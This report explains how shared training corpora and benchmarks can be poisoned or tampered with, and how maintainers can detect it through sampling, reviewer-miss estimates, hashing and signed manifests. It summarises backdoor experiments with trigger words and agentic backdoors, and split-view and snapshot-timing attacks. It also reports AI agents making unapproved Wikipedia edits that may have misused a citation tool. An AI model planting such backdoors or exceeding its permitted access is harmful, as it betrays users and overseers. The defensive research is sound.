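# Detecting coordinated tampering in shared AI training and benchmark datasets

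## Shared datasets and how they can be tampered with

A shared dataset is a training corpus or benchmark that many independent people can add to or change. Companies train language models on text from wikis, public code repositories and ordinary websites. They then measure the models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key (the answers or tests used to judge whether a model is right). Volunteers and strangers write much of both. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) point out in *Small edits, large models* that Wikipedia appears in nearly every major training corpus, usually with extra weight.

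Anyone who can improve such a dataset can also damage it. Tampering means deliberately changing a dataset while hiding the purpose of the change from its other users. Poisoning is tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. An edit here means one recorded change, and an item means one unit of the dataset, such as a document, an image or a benchmark question with its answer. A contributor means an account rather than a person, because one person or program may run several accounts. Wikipedia's editors call such accounts sockpuppets when the operator keeps the link between them secret.

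*Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes nine sockpuppet accounts that targeted pages in five swing districts during the US midterm elections. On 21 September, one of them, 4hgoat, rewrote the "Political positions" section of the page on Amish Shah, the Democratic nominee in Arizona's 1st congressional district, and deleted text that called him a "moderate Democrat". The operator was presumably trying to influence voters, not language models, but a developer who copied Wikipedia before anyone reverted the change would have copied the altered text too.

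### From a wiki edit to a trained model

On most wiki pages, a contributor's edit goes live at once. Other contributors can amend or remove it, and administrators can lock the page or block the account. But once a developer takes a snapshot (a copy of a changing source at one time) for use as data, the wiki's editors can't correct the copy. In 2005, Wikipedia's biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler contained false statements for about four months, and after Wikipedia replaced the page, they stayed up for another three weeks on sites that copied from it. Those sites refreshed their copies, but a training corpus keeps a bad sentence until somebody rebuilds it. A tamperer who knows the copying schedule can time an edit so that the snapshot captures it before anyone removes it.

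After the snapshot is taken, text extraction strips menus and other page elements, and filtering removes most of what remains. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much hostile text gets through in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied reader comments on ordinary web pages, not wiki edits, but most of the steps are the same for both.

| Step | Who controls it | Share that passes |
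|---|---|---|
| The page carries public comments | Site owner | 3.4% |
| The comment survives crawling and text extraction | Data provider or model developer | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters (length, repetition, blocked sites) | Model developer | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | Model developer | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | Model developer | 47.1% |
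| All steps together | | 0.13% |

The last row is the product of the others. A tamperer has little or no direct control over any step and must rely on chance, but the chances are not hopeless. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus whose filters the study used. The figures come from a simulation in which Graf and colleagues inserted short question-and-answer texts into stored copies of pages, replacing existing text, instead of posting them. They tested only one filtering pipeline, and other developers' filters may let more or less through. The starting conditions also differ for a wiki edit, because nearly every page is open to editing but other editors may be watching.

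The filters judge a document as a whole and look for poor writing, spam and the wrong language, so they miss a single false sentence in a well-written article. Some developers also have a model rewrite the text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the cruder poison, such as strings meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two thirds of the false claims written in plain prose survived.

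Training is the last stage. The developer decides how much weight each source gets, how often the model trains on it, and what further training follows. Outsiders can no longer change anything, and undoing the effect of a bad item may require retraining the model from scratch.

### From a question to a leaderboard score

Developers collect wiki text from the web to train models, so someone can tamper with a dataset by posting bad text on a wiki. *Data Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) calls this passive manipulation. In active manipulation, an outsider sends bad samples directly to whoever assembles the dataset. Benchmarks that take questions from the public are open to active manipulation.

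An author writes a benchmark question and its answer, and perhaps, for a programming task, a test that the model's code must pass. Reviewers can reject the question or ask for changes. The maintainer, who has the final say over the files, decides which questions to publish and which to hold back, then puts out a release. Users find mistakes and propose corrections, so the answer key keeps changing after people have begun to rely on it. An evaluator, often the company that made the model, runs the model on some release of the benchmark and controls the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts and the scoring program. Whoever runs the leaderboard chooses which results to list and whether to show scores from different releases together.

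A benchmark is small, so changing a few items can noticeably shift its scores. Suppose it has 500 questions, and ten contributors each persuade the maintainer to "correct" a different answer to the wrong one that model A gives. Model A gains 2 percentage points, and a rival that had all ten right loses 2. Although each contributor changed only one item, the gap between the models has moved by 4 points, which may be enough to change which one ranks first.

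### What a tamperer may want

The best-known aim of poisoning is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. In text, the trigger can be a particular word, a sentence or even a style of writing, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). Without the trigger, the model performs as well as before, so ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. An attacker may need surprisingly few documents to plant a backdoor (about 250 in one experiment that Graf and colleagues cite).

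A tamperer can slant a model on one subject without using a trigger, for example by making it favour one company whenever a user asks about it. Graf and colleagues trained small models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, on web text mixed with passages favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these passages made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model favoured the intended name in 71.5% of test comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. They then gave both models the usual further training on unpoisoned example conversations, and the difference shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The slant was easy to plant but mostly wore off, at least with this training recipe. These results may not carry over to the models people use, which are far larger.

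Some tamperers may only want to make a model worse. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey mainly of attacks on image classifiers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) called poisoning "indiscriminate" if it raises the error rate on everything and "targeted" if it causes errors on chosen inputs. General damage is probably the hardest aim to hide, because any routine test of the model will show it.

Tampering can also aim to raise one model's rank on a benchmark, which requires no access to training data. The tamperer can change the benchmark's answers, get questions withdrawn that the favoured model does badly on, or add questions that suit it. This misleads people about how good the model is without changing the model, so the term "poisoning" does not cover it.

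### Four explanations for one line in a log

An edit log typically holds an account name, a time, the old text, the new text and perhaps a comment. An account could change the answer marked correct for a benchmark question from B to C, even though B was right.

The contributor may have misread the question. Honest mistakes are common, and people who make them can usually explain them and will often fix them when asked. The change may also be vandalism. Open vandalism, such as obscenities, nonsense or a page replaced with a slogan, makes little effort to pass as a contribution, so Wikipedia's volunteers and automated programs recognise and undo most of it quickly. A wrong letter in an answer key could be vandalism too, though vandalism is usually more obvious.

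The contributor may also have known that B was right and deliberately recorded C for an undisclosed reason. This is individual tampering if it comes from a single account, and coordinated tampering if it comes from several accounts that share a plan or an operator. By this definition, one person running nine sockpuppets is engaged in coordinated tampering, and so is a program that runs a thousand accounts.

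All four produce the same line, so the changed text alone can't show whether the cause was a slip or a bribe. 4hgoat's deletion of "moderate Democrat" from a politician's page is also ambiguous on its own, because an honest editor might well remove the phrase as unsupported praise. The edits that accompanied it make that innocent explanation hard to sustain.

Even the organization that hosts a shared resource may not be able to say for certain who tampered with it or why. In *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation reported unapproved edits by what it believed were AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI. Almost all were tests in "sandbox" areas. A few altered the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation thought these were "potentially malicious" attempts to use the tool as a relay for fetching data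 from other sites. OpenAI said it was working with Wikimedia to review the activity, according to the Gulf News article *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. Although the foundation hosts the sites and has its own security teams, it was still tentative about who ran the agents and what the edits were for.

Wikipedia's guideline *Assume good faith* tells editors not to attribute an action to malice without specific evidence, though it does not ask them to ignore obvious evidence. The same rule suits dataset maintainers who can't tell whether an error is deliberate. They can remove a wrong answer without deciding why somebody put it there, but they need more evidence to accuse the contributor.

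### What "subtle" and "coordinated" add

In the rest of this report, an edit is subtle if it would pass a fair reviewer who saw only that edit. Cinà and colleagues drew a similar distinction in earlier work on image classifiers. They separated label-flip attacks, which attach a wrong label to an unchanged picture, from clean-label attacks, which alter the picture imperceptibly and leave a label that any human checker would confirm. A reviewer who compares pictures with labels can catch a label-flip attack but not a clean-label one.

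People can tamper with wiki text more subtly by dropping an adjective, moving a criticism further down the page, or adding something true but selective. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism alleged that consultants for a London public relations firm had secretly removed criticism from the page of AGRA, an African farming initiative, and identified a network of 26 sockpuppets, according to the campaign group U.S. Right to Know in *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*. Commenting on the Bureau's story in Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), researcher Alberto Fittarelli thought that such edits make a narrative credible "precisely because they are hardly noticeable".

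When edits are coordinated, the harm or the evidence of coordination lies in the edits as a group. Ten deletions that are each defensible can remove all the criticism from a page. Accounts that never disagree, turn up within the same hour and push in the same direction are suspicious, even if each of the ten has a good argument. Even a careful reviewer will miss these patterns when checking edits one at a time.

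Coordination alone is not tampering. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group of volunteers, made 125 edits across 115 pages to add more about animal welfare to articles on restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. The edits were sourced and followed Wikipedia's rules. Brazilek and colleagues, who belong to animal welfare organisations, further trained a small existing model on 118 of the group's passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages, then estimated how much each passage influenced the model's predictions. On animal welfare questions, the ten most influential passages all came from the group in each of five runs. On other questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten did, about what chance would give. Because the comparison passages were not about animal welfare, anyone's text on the subject might have been just as influential. Whether such a campaign is tampering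 depends on whether its members hid what they were doing, and the paper does not report what they told other editors.

### How good is a check?

Any method for finding tampered edits can miss some of them and wrongly flag honest edits. The detection rate is the share of tampered edits that the method flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest edits that it flags. Here are invented counts for a dataset with 100,000 edits, 200 of them tampered.

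| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered edits | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest edits | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| All edits | 1,158 | 98,842 | 100,000 |

The detection rate is 160 out of 200, or 80%, and the false-positive rate is 998 out of 99,800, or 1%. Even at these rates, about six in seven flagged edits are honest, because honest edits far outnumber tampered ones. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, the check would flag only about 100 honest edits, and most flags would be correct. When tampering is rare, lowering the false-positive rate often helps more than raising the detection rate.

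False alarms take up the reviewer's time, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* warns that they can also lead to the removal of legitimate but unusual examples, leaving a poorer dataset. It adds that it is hard to establish which data are poisoned. In practice the maintainer doesn't have the figures in the top row of the table, so estimating a detection rate requires tampering that is already known, either from an old case or from edits planted as a test.

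### Where to begin

A sensible first step is to calculate how many tampered items a random sample of a given size could miss, so that the maintainer knows how far to trust a clean sample. Recording versions comes next, because without a fixed copy and a history of changes, the maintainer has nothing to compare against or restore. Supporting contributors who know the material comes before statistical tests, since they will find many of the bad edits if they have the tools and authority to undo them. The maintainer can then test whether accounts acted together more than independent people would, and check whether the content of their edits and the benchmark answers leans in a common direction. Tracing effects in a trained model is slower and more expensive, and it works better with a list of suspect items. Restoration comes last, when there is enough evidence to decide which edits to remove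 and which honest work to keep.

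## What a random check can and cannot catch

The simplest way to look for tampering is to draw some items at random and read them. Suppose a fraction p of a dataset's items are bad. One random item is honest with probability 1 − p, and n random items are all honest with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad item is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Drawing a bad item isn't enough, because the reviewer still has to recognise it. Let d be the chance that a reviewer who reads a bad item sees that something is wrong with it. Each draw now exposes a bad item with probability pd, so the chance of finding at least one is

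1 − (1 − pd)^n

Both formulas are slightly off when the reviewer never reads the same item twice, but the error is tiny if the sample is a small part of the dataset.

Take a corpus of 10 million documents, 250 of them bad, so that p is one in 40,000.

| Documents read | Chance that at least one is bad | Chance of recognising one if d is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 22% | 7% |
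| 120,000 | 95% | 59% |
| 400,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Even a random check of 10,000 documents would usually find no tampered ones, and with a false-positive rate of 1% it would produce about 100 false alarms. Larger samples take much longer to read. At one minute per document, one person would need 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year, to read 120,000 documents, and more than three working years to read 400,000.

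Random sampling can reveal that someone has tampered with a dataset, which may justify a wider search, but it is a poor way to clean one. A sample of 120,000 documents contains three of the 250 bad ones on average, so removing those leaves about 247 in the corpus.

### A fixed number of bad documents

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether an attacker needs a certain share of the training data or only a certain number of documents. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, which is 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on about 10 and 40 tokens per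 parameter, so the smallest training set had 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times.

Each bad document contained up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, the team had the models continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for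 the 600-million-parameter model on its standard training set, and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The same pattern appeared when they gave finished models a little further training. They taught GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 bad examples were enough to make the trigger work more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

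If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents, those documents make up a smaller share of a larger dataset, so a random sample has to grow in proportion to the dataset to catch them. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 such documents, a reviewer must read about 1.2% of the dataset, whatever its size. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a corpus of 260 billion tokens has 260 million documents, and the reviewer must read about 3 million of them.

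The experiment shows that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in a raw model, but nobody has shown that they would compromise a finished product. The experiment stopped before the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller trial with the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues found that about 100 corrective examples brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Random gibberish is also easy to recognise, so d would be close to 1 for this attack, and a simple filter might remove the gibberish before anyone had to read it.

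### Attacks that need more

Harder behaviours seem to take more bad data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, then gave them ordinary, clean training as command-line agents. When the bad text made up 0.1% of the tokens, their 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of the test prompts. With 2,500 bad documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the figure was 1.4%. Ten times as many bad documents as in Souly's experiment therefore had only a small effect. Each result comes from a single training run. The corpus was also always the same size, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of bad documents from the effect of their share.

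For other kinds of harm, the share of corrupted training data does matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text as that share rises. This loss of quality grew roughly as a power of the share, with an exponent that varied with the size of the model and the length of training. The success of the hidden-preference attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) also depended on the share.

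Random sampling works much better against attacks like these. If one document in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one, but the reviewer may not recognise it. Hu and colleagues wrote some of their bad documents as imitation chat transcripts and others as ordinary technical prose, such as a note describing a routine software fix. A reviewer would find the prose harder to spot. It was also more effective when the trigger was an ordinary file path, working on 92.7% of prompts compared with 3.2% for the transcripts.

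### Why single items hide coordination

So far each bad document has been bad on its own, like a page of gibberish. The evidence of a coordinated campaign is in how the edits relate to each other, and sampling separates related edits. A reviewer can notice that two accounts made matching deletions within an hour only if both deletions are in the sample.

A 1% random sample has a 1 in 100 chance of including any given edit, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both edits in a given pair. A campaign of 40 edits has 780 pairs (40 × 39 / 2), so the sample would include about 0.08 pairs on average. It has a 33% chance of including at least one of the 40 edits, but only a 6% chance of including two or more. Even two matching edits would rarely convince anyone that they were coordinated, since honest people often make similar changes.

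The maintainer can keep related edits together with cluster sampling, which means sampling groups, such as contributors, pages or days, and reading every edit in each chosen group. The table compares the options for an invented campaign of 40 edits, spread evenly across ten accounts, eight pages and four days. In every row, the maintainer samples 1% of the units.

| Unit sampled | Chance of drawing any of the 40 edits | Expected pairs in the sample |
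|---|---|---|
| Single edits | 33% | 0.08 |
| Contributors | 10% | 0.67 |
| Pages | 8% | 0.87 |
| Days | 4% | 1.86 |

The average workload is about the same in each row. Larger groups preserve more of the evidence but give the maintainer fewer chances to sample any of the campaign's edits. They also reduce the effective sample size behind a clean result. If one operator's accounts made all the bad edits, 5,000 edits from 20 contributors count as a sample of 20, not 5,000.

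The best unit to sample depends on what the tamperers had in common, which the maintainer doesn't know in advance. Reading an account's whole history would have helped with the sockpuppet 4hgoat, but it would fail against an operator who opens a new account for every edit. Sampling pages would catch a group that removes criticism from one article over several months, but not a group that changes one sentence in each of 40 articles. Sampling by day works well for a burst of activity but badly for a slow campaign.

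A reasonable compromise is to sample single edits and then check the rest of each account's history, the other recent changes to the page, and other activity in the same hour. This keeps the 33% chance of sampling an edit from the campaign. However, it takes far more work per edit, and the reviewer has to do it for every sampled edit because subtle tampering doesn't look suspicious.

### Drawing a better sample

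A reviewer who checks a uniform sample will mostly read documents where tampering is unlikely or would matter little. Based on the share of Wikipedia articles that Graf and colleagues give for Dolma 3, a random 10,000 documents from that corpus would include only about seven.

Risk-weighted sampling means checking some parts of a dataset more heavily than others. Suppose 1 million of the 10 million documents in the earlier example come from pages that changed shortly before the snapshot, and that group contains 200 of the 250 bad documents. A maintainer who draws 8,000 documents from that group and 2,000 from the rest has an 80% chance of drawing at least one bad document, compared with 22% for a uniform sample of the same size.

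The gain depends on guessing correctly where the tampering is. If the tamperers knew about the weighting and put all 250 documents in the other 9 million, the chance would fall to about 5%, worse than with no weighting at all. The maintainer should therefore still sample a fair number of documents from the parts that look safe, and keep the exact weights private. Weighting also complicates any estimate of the total number of bad documents. In this example, each bad document found in the risky group counts as 125, because the reviewer read one in 125 of that group, and each one found elsewhere counts as 4,500.

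It also makes sense to weight the sample by length. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page "could always simply make the webpage bigger". Sampling every document with equal probability would then give a poor estimate of how much bad text a model trains on. Sampling passages in proportion to their length and the number of times the model will train on them gives a better estimate.

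A contributor who knows which items the maintainer will check can avoid tampering with those. Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the bad documents before the defender inspects the data. The maintainer loses that advantage by announcing the sample, or drawing it predictably, while people can still change the data. It is better to freeze the data before drawing the sample.

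A clean sample from a frozen dataset is no evidence about edits made after the freeze. Freezing the data also doesn't stop a dishonest maintainer from drawing samples until one comes out clean. One remedy is to announce the selection program in advance and seed it with a public random number, such as a lottery result, that nobody could have known when the data were frozen.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

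All of these calculations depend on d, which reviewers can't work out from the bad items they find because they don't know how many they have missed. To estimate it, the maintainer can alter some items in a private copy of the sample and count how many of them the reviewers flag. If they flag 15 of 50, the estimate of d is 30%.

Fifty planted errors make a small test. A 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 50 runs from about 19% to 44%, so for the corpus with 250 bad documents, a 95% chance of detection could require a sample of about 270,000 to 630,000 documents. Planting more errors narrows the range. The maintainer must also keep a list of the planted errors and make sure that none reach the released dataset.

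The bigger difficulty is that real tamperers may be more careful than the person who wrote the planted errors, in which case the true d is lower than the measured one. An average d can also hide differences between campaigns. Reviewers with a d of 30% might recognise three in ten of the edits in any campaign, or every edit in three campaigns out of ten and none in the rest. In the second case, a larger sample cannot raise the chance of detecting a campaign above 30%. Planting several kinds of error and reporting d for each helps to distinguish these cases.

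A second method needs no planted errors. Two reviewers read the same items without consulting each other. Suppose that the first finds 30 bad items and the second finds 20, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If the second reviewer also finds 40% of all the bad items, then the 20 they found imply a total of 20 / 0.4 = 50. The general formula is

total ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

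The reviewers have found 38 different items between them, so about 12 remain. Ecologists use the same reasoning, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in the next catch. With counts this small, the total could plausibly be anything from 38 to the low 60s.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method needs only three totals: the defects found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both. Here the totals are 18, 8 and 12. The reviewers must record their findings separately. If the first reviewer removes each bad item before the second starts, they will have no findings in common and the formula will be useless.

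The method also requires that the two reviewers succeed and fail independently. Tampering makes that unlikely, because edits written to look harmless will look harmless to both of them. Suppose the dataset has 100 bad items, 50 of them crude and 50 too subtle for either reviewer to see. The first reviewer finds 30 of the crude ones, the second finds 20, and on average they have 12 in common. These are the same counts as before, so the formula again gives 50, and it would still give 50 if there were a thousand subtle items. The method can only estimate how many items remain among those that at least one reviewer had some chance of catching.

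Statisticians have found the same problem in public health, where researchers combine two lists of patients to estimate how many people have a disease. *On the estimation of population size*, a 2017 paper on such lists, explains that people on one list are often more likely to be on the other, which makes the estimate too low. Even mild dependence can make it much too low. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) simulated three searches in which an individual found by the first had a 60% chance of being found by the second, compared with 50% for everyone else. Together, the searches missed 12.5% of the population, but the standard assumption of independence put that share at 4.6%. The simulation used a million draws, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

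The formula can also give too high a total. This happens if one reviewer concentrates on medical text and the other on computer code, because they will find few of the same items. *A new integrated likelihood for estimating population size in dependent dual-record system* (2019) describes this problem in records of children seriously injured in road accidents in Northumbria. Being on one list apparently made a child less likely to be on the other, and the usual formula greatly overestimated the number of injuries.

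The two reviewers are less likely to miss the same things if one checks sources while the other compares old and new versions, though this doesn't guarantee that their findings are independent. If a dataset may contain subtle tampering, it is safer to treat the capture–recapture estimate as a rough minimum, provided that both reviewers examined the same part of the dataset.

### After a clean sample

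The reviewer often finds nothing. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, recommends a rule for such cases that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients had a complication, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 3/n. The rule follows from the first formula in this section, because the probability of a clean sample, (1 − p)^n, is about 5% when p is 3/n and lower when p is higher.

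For a dataset, the reviewer's misses raise the bound to 3/(nd). If perfect reviewers find no bad documents in a sample of 10,000 from the corpus of 10 million, the maintainer can be 95% confident that the corpus contains no more than 3,000. If reviewers catch only 30% of the bad documents they see, the bound is 10,000, or 40 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. For a benchmark of a few hundred questions, the maintainer can check the whole answer key instead of sampling.

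The bound is an upper limit on the share of bad items, not an estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that people who use it as an estimate to be cautious may make worse decisions. Suppose a maintainer has read 300 items from one source and 30,000 from another and found nothing wrong in either, which gives bounds of 1% and 0.01%. A maintainer who took these for estimates would conclude that the first source was 100 times worse and might drop it, even though the bounds differ only because fewer of its items have been read.

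Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the sample result with whatever else is known. Suppose a maintainer initially thought there was a 10% chance that someone had planted 250 bad documents among the 10 million, and a 90% chance that there were none. A clean sample of 10,000 would lower the 10% to about 8% if reviewers recognise every bad document, or to about 9% if they recognise only 30% of them. A clean sample of 120,000 would lower it to below 1% with perfect reviewers, but only to about 4% with reviewers who recognise 30%.

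## Fixing each version and recording who changed it

A clean sample describes one version of a dataset, so it doesn't help someone who trains on a slightly different copy. The maintainer has to fix each version so that anyone can check that a copy matches it. The maintainer also needs the dataset's provenance, a record of where each item came from and who changed it, when and how.

Much of the research on poisoning assumes that an attacker can get bad data into a training set and studies the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could insert the data in the first place. They found two ways to do it, one for datasets that users download piece by piece from the web and one for snapshots of wikis.

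### Content that changes after review

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures themselves, because storing the pictures would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures separately. The maintainer may have looked at a picture in 2021, but whoever controls its address in 2023 decides what a user receives that year. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this "split-view poisoning", because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

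Control of an address can change hands cheaply, because anyone can buy a domain name that its owner has let lapse. The team checked the prices of lapsed domains in ten datasets. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M (roughly 41,000 and 75,000 images, respectively). New datasets were exposed too, because domains can lapse while the data is being collected. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 already hosted 0.1% of its images.

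Such small shares can matter. The team swapped 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the result. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in changing how the model classified a chosen picture. The team also bought six lapsed domains for each dataset, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

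The study showed that the attack was cheap and feasible, but it found no sign that anyone had carried it out. In one dataset, a single domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, and the new owner was only showing advertisements.

The remedy is a content hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. Carlini and colleagues recommend a function called SHA-256, which produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The maintainer publishes a hash next to each picture's address, and the user's download program discards any picture whose hash doesn't match.

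This protection discards a lot of data when honest websites change their files. The team compared the original pictures in the Conceptual Captions 3M dataset with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or recompress their images, and any such change breaks the match. A strict check would have thrown away 62% of the pictures that users could still download. A perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures similar codes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can alter a picture while preserving its perceptual hash.

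After the team contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes. The team also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. Hashes only help if download scripts check them. Two older datasets of faces already had hashes, but for each dataset, only one of the six popular download scripts that the team examined checked them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

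### Edits timed for a snapshot

The second attack, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, times a wiki edit so that a snapshot includes it. At the time of the study, Wikipedia published snapshots of its English articles twice a month. The copying took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order, so an outsider could estimate when it would reach a given page. The researchers' predictions were usually accurate to within about 30 minutes. They allowed another 30 minutes because they were unsure of the true copying times, so a tamperer could place an edit within about an hour of the copy.

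They then examined 18 months of edits that other contributors had undone and found that about 32% had stayed up for more than an hour. Combining the two measurements, they estimated that well-timed edits could have entered the snapshot on 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and got results from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

The 6.5% figure is more useful as the chance that one timed edit to a typical Wikipedia article gets into the snapshot, about 1 in 15, than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could have poisoned. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its account blocks would have stopped an attempt on that scale. For ethical reasons, the team made no test edits, and it chose cautious assumptions that probably make the estimate too low. The estimate also applies only to edits that somebody eventually undoes, since a subtle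 edit that nobody notices doesn't need good timing.

### Making snapshots harder to exploit

One defence is to copy the pages in a random order. If the copying takes 24 hours, a tamperer who wants to be sure an edit gets into the snapshot must keep it in place all day. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours, so a random order would keep out about 90% of bad edits. By the same reasoning, spreading the copying over a week would keep out about 98%. But pages in the same snapshot would then differ in age by up to a week, and an article might contradict the list that links to it.

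That calculation assumes that nobody puts the edit back. Carlini and colleagues warn that the protection is weaker if one operator has several accounts. If ten accounts each restored a bad edit once, and it lasted 2.5 hours each time, it would stay up all day, although Wikipedia's administrators would probably lock the page long before that.

As a second defence, the maintainer can hold a copy of the pages for a day and apply any corrections made in the meantime before releasing it. In the team's data, contributors made about half of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would therefore cut such vandalism in a snapshot by a factor of five. The maintainer should apply only corrections from trusted reviewers, because tamperers could otherwise use the waiting period to delete honest text.

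An extra day's delay hardly matters for a monthly snapshot, since users already work with text that may be weeks old. It matters more to a developer who wants the latest text. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, streams every change as it happens, so developers can keep a corpus current without rebuilding it. But a developer who applies each change immediately takes in bad edits before anyone has reviewed them. Holding each change for a day would restore the protection but lose much of the speed.

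The strictest rule is to take the last version of each page that survived review. A maintainer could define this as the last version that a trusted reviewer approved, or the last one that stood for seven days. Under the seven-day rule, every change is at least a week old before it enters the dataset, and busy pages fall much further behind. Suppose contributors edit a candidate's page every two days during an election campaign. No version from the campaign stands for seven days, so the snapshot uses a version from before the campaign. The rule also gives quiet pages little protection, because a bad edit can last a week if nobody looks at the page.

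Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the problem before publishing. The snapshot schedule has since changed, though not necessarily for that reason. In January 2026, engineers recorded on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker, that they were ending the mid-month snapshots and deprecating the old article files in favour of a newer format. Wikimedia's download page now describes the snapshots as monthly. This gives a tamperer fewer snapshots to target, but the monthly schedule doesn't in itself make the time of each copy harder to predict.

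### Building the record

After choosing when to take a snapshot, a maintainer can fix its contents, starting by hashing every item, including all the parts that affect how people use it. LAION once released hashes that covered each image's web address and caption but not the image itself, so they couldn't reveal a swapped image. For a benchmark question, the hash should cover the wording, the answer options, the correct answer and any test program. Text extraction and filtering also change the data, so the maintainer should hash each document before and after processing.

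The next step is to put the hashes in a manifest, which is a list of everything in the dataset. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a typical manifest for AI models, in which each entry gives a file's path and hash. A dataset manifest should also give the version number and, for a training corpus, how many times the model will train on each item.

A tamperer who can replace the dataset can probably replace an unprotected manifest too, so the maintainer digitally signs the manifest with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest. Publishing the public key somewhere other than the dataset's own page is safer, because one stolen password then doesn't give a tamperer control of both.

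Manifests fix the contents of each version, and the edit history records the changes between versions. Here is an invented entry for a change to a benchmark's answer key.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Question 212, including its answer |
| Source | Correction form on the benchmark's website |
| Contributor | Account "kestrel9" |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 09:32 UTC |
| Processing step | Answer changed from B to C, approved by account "mlee" |
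| Hash before | 7c1e… |
| Hash after | e09a… |

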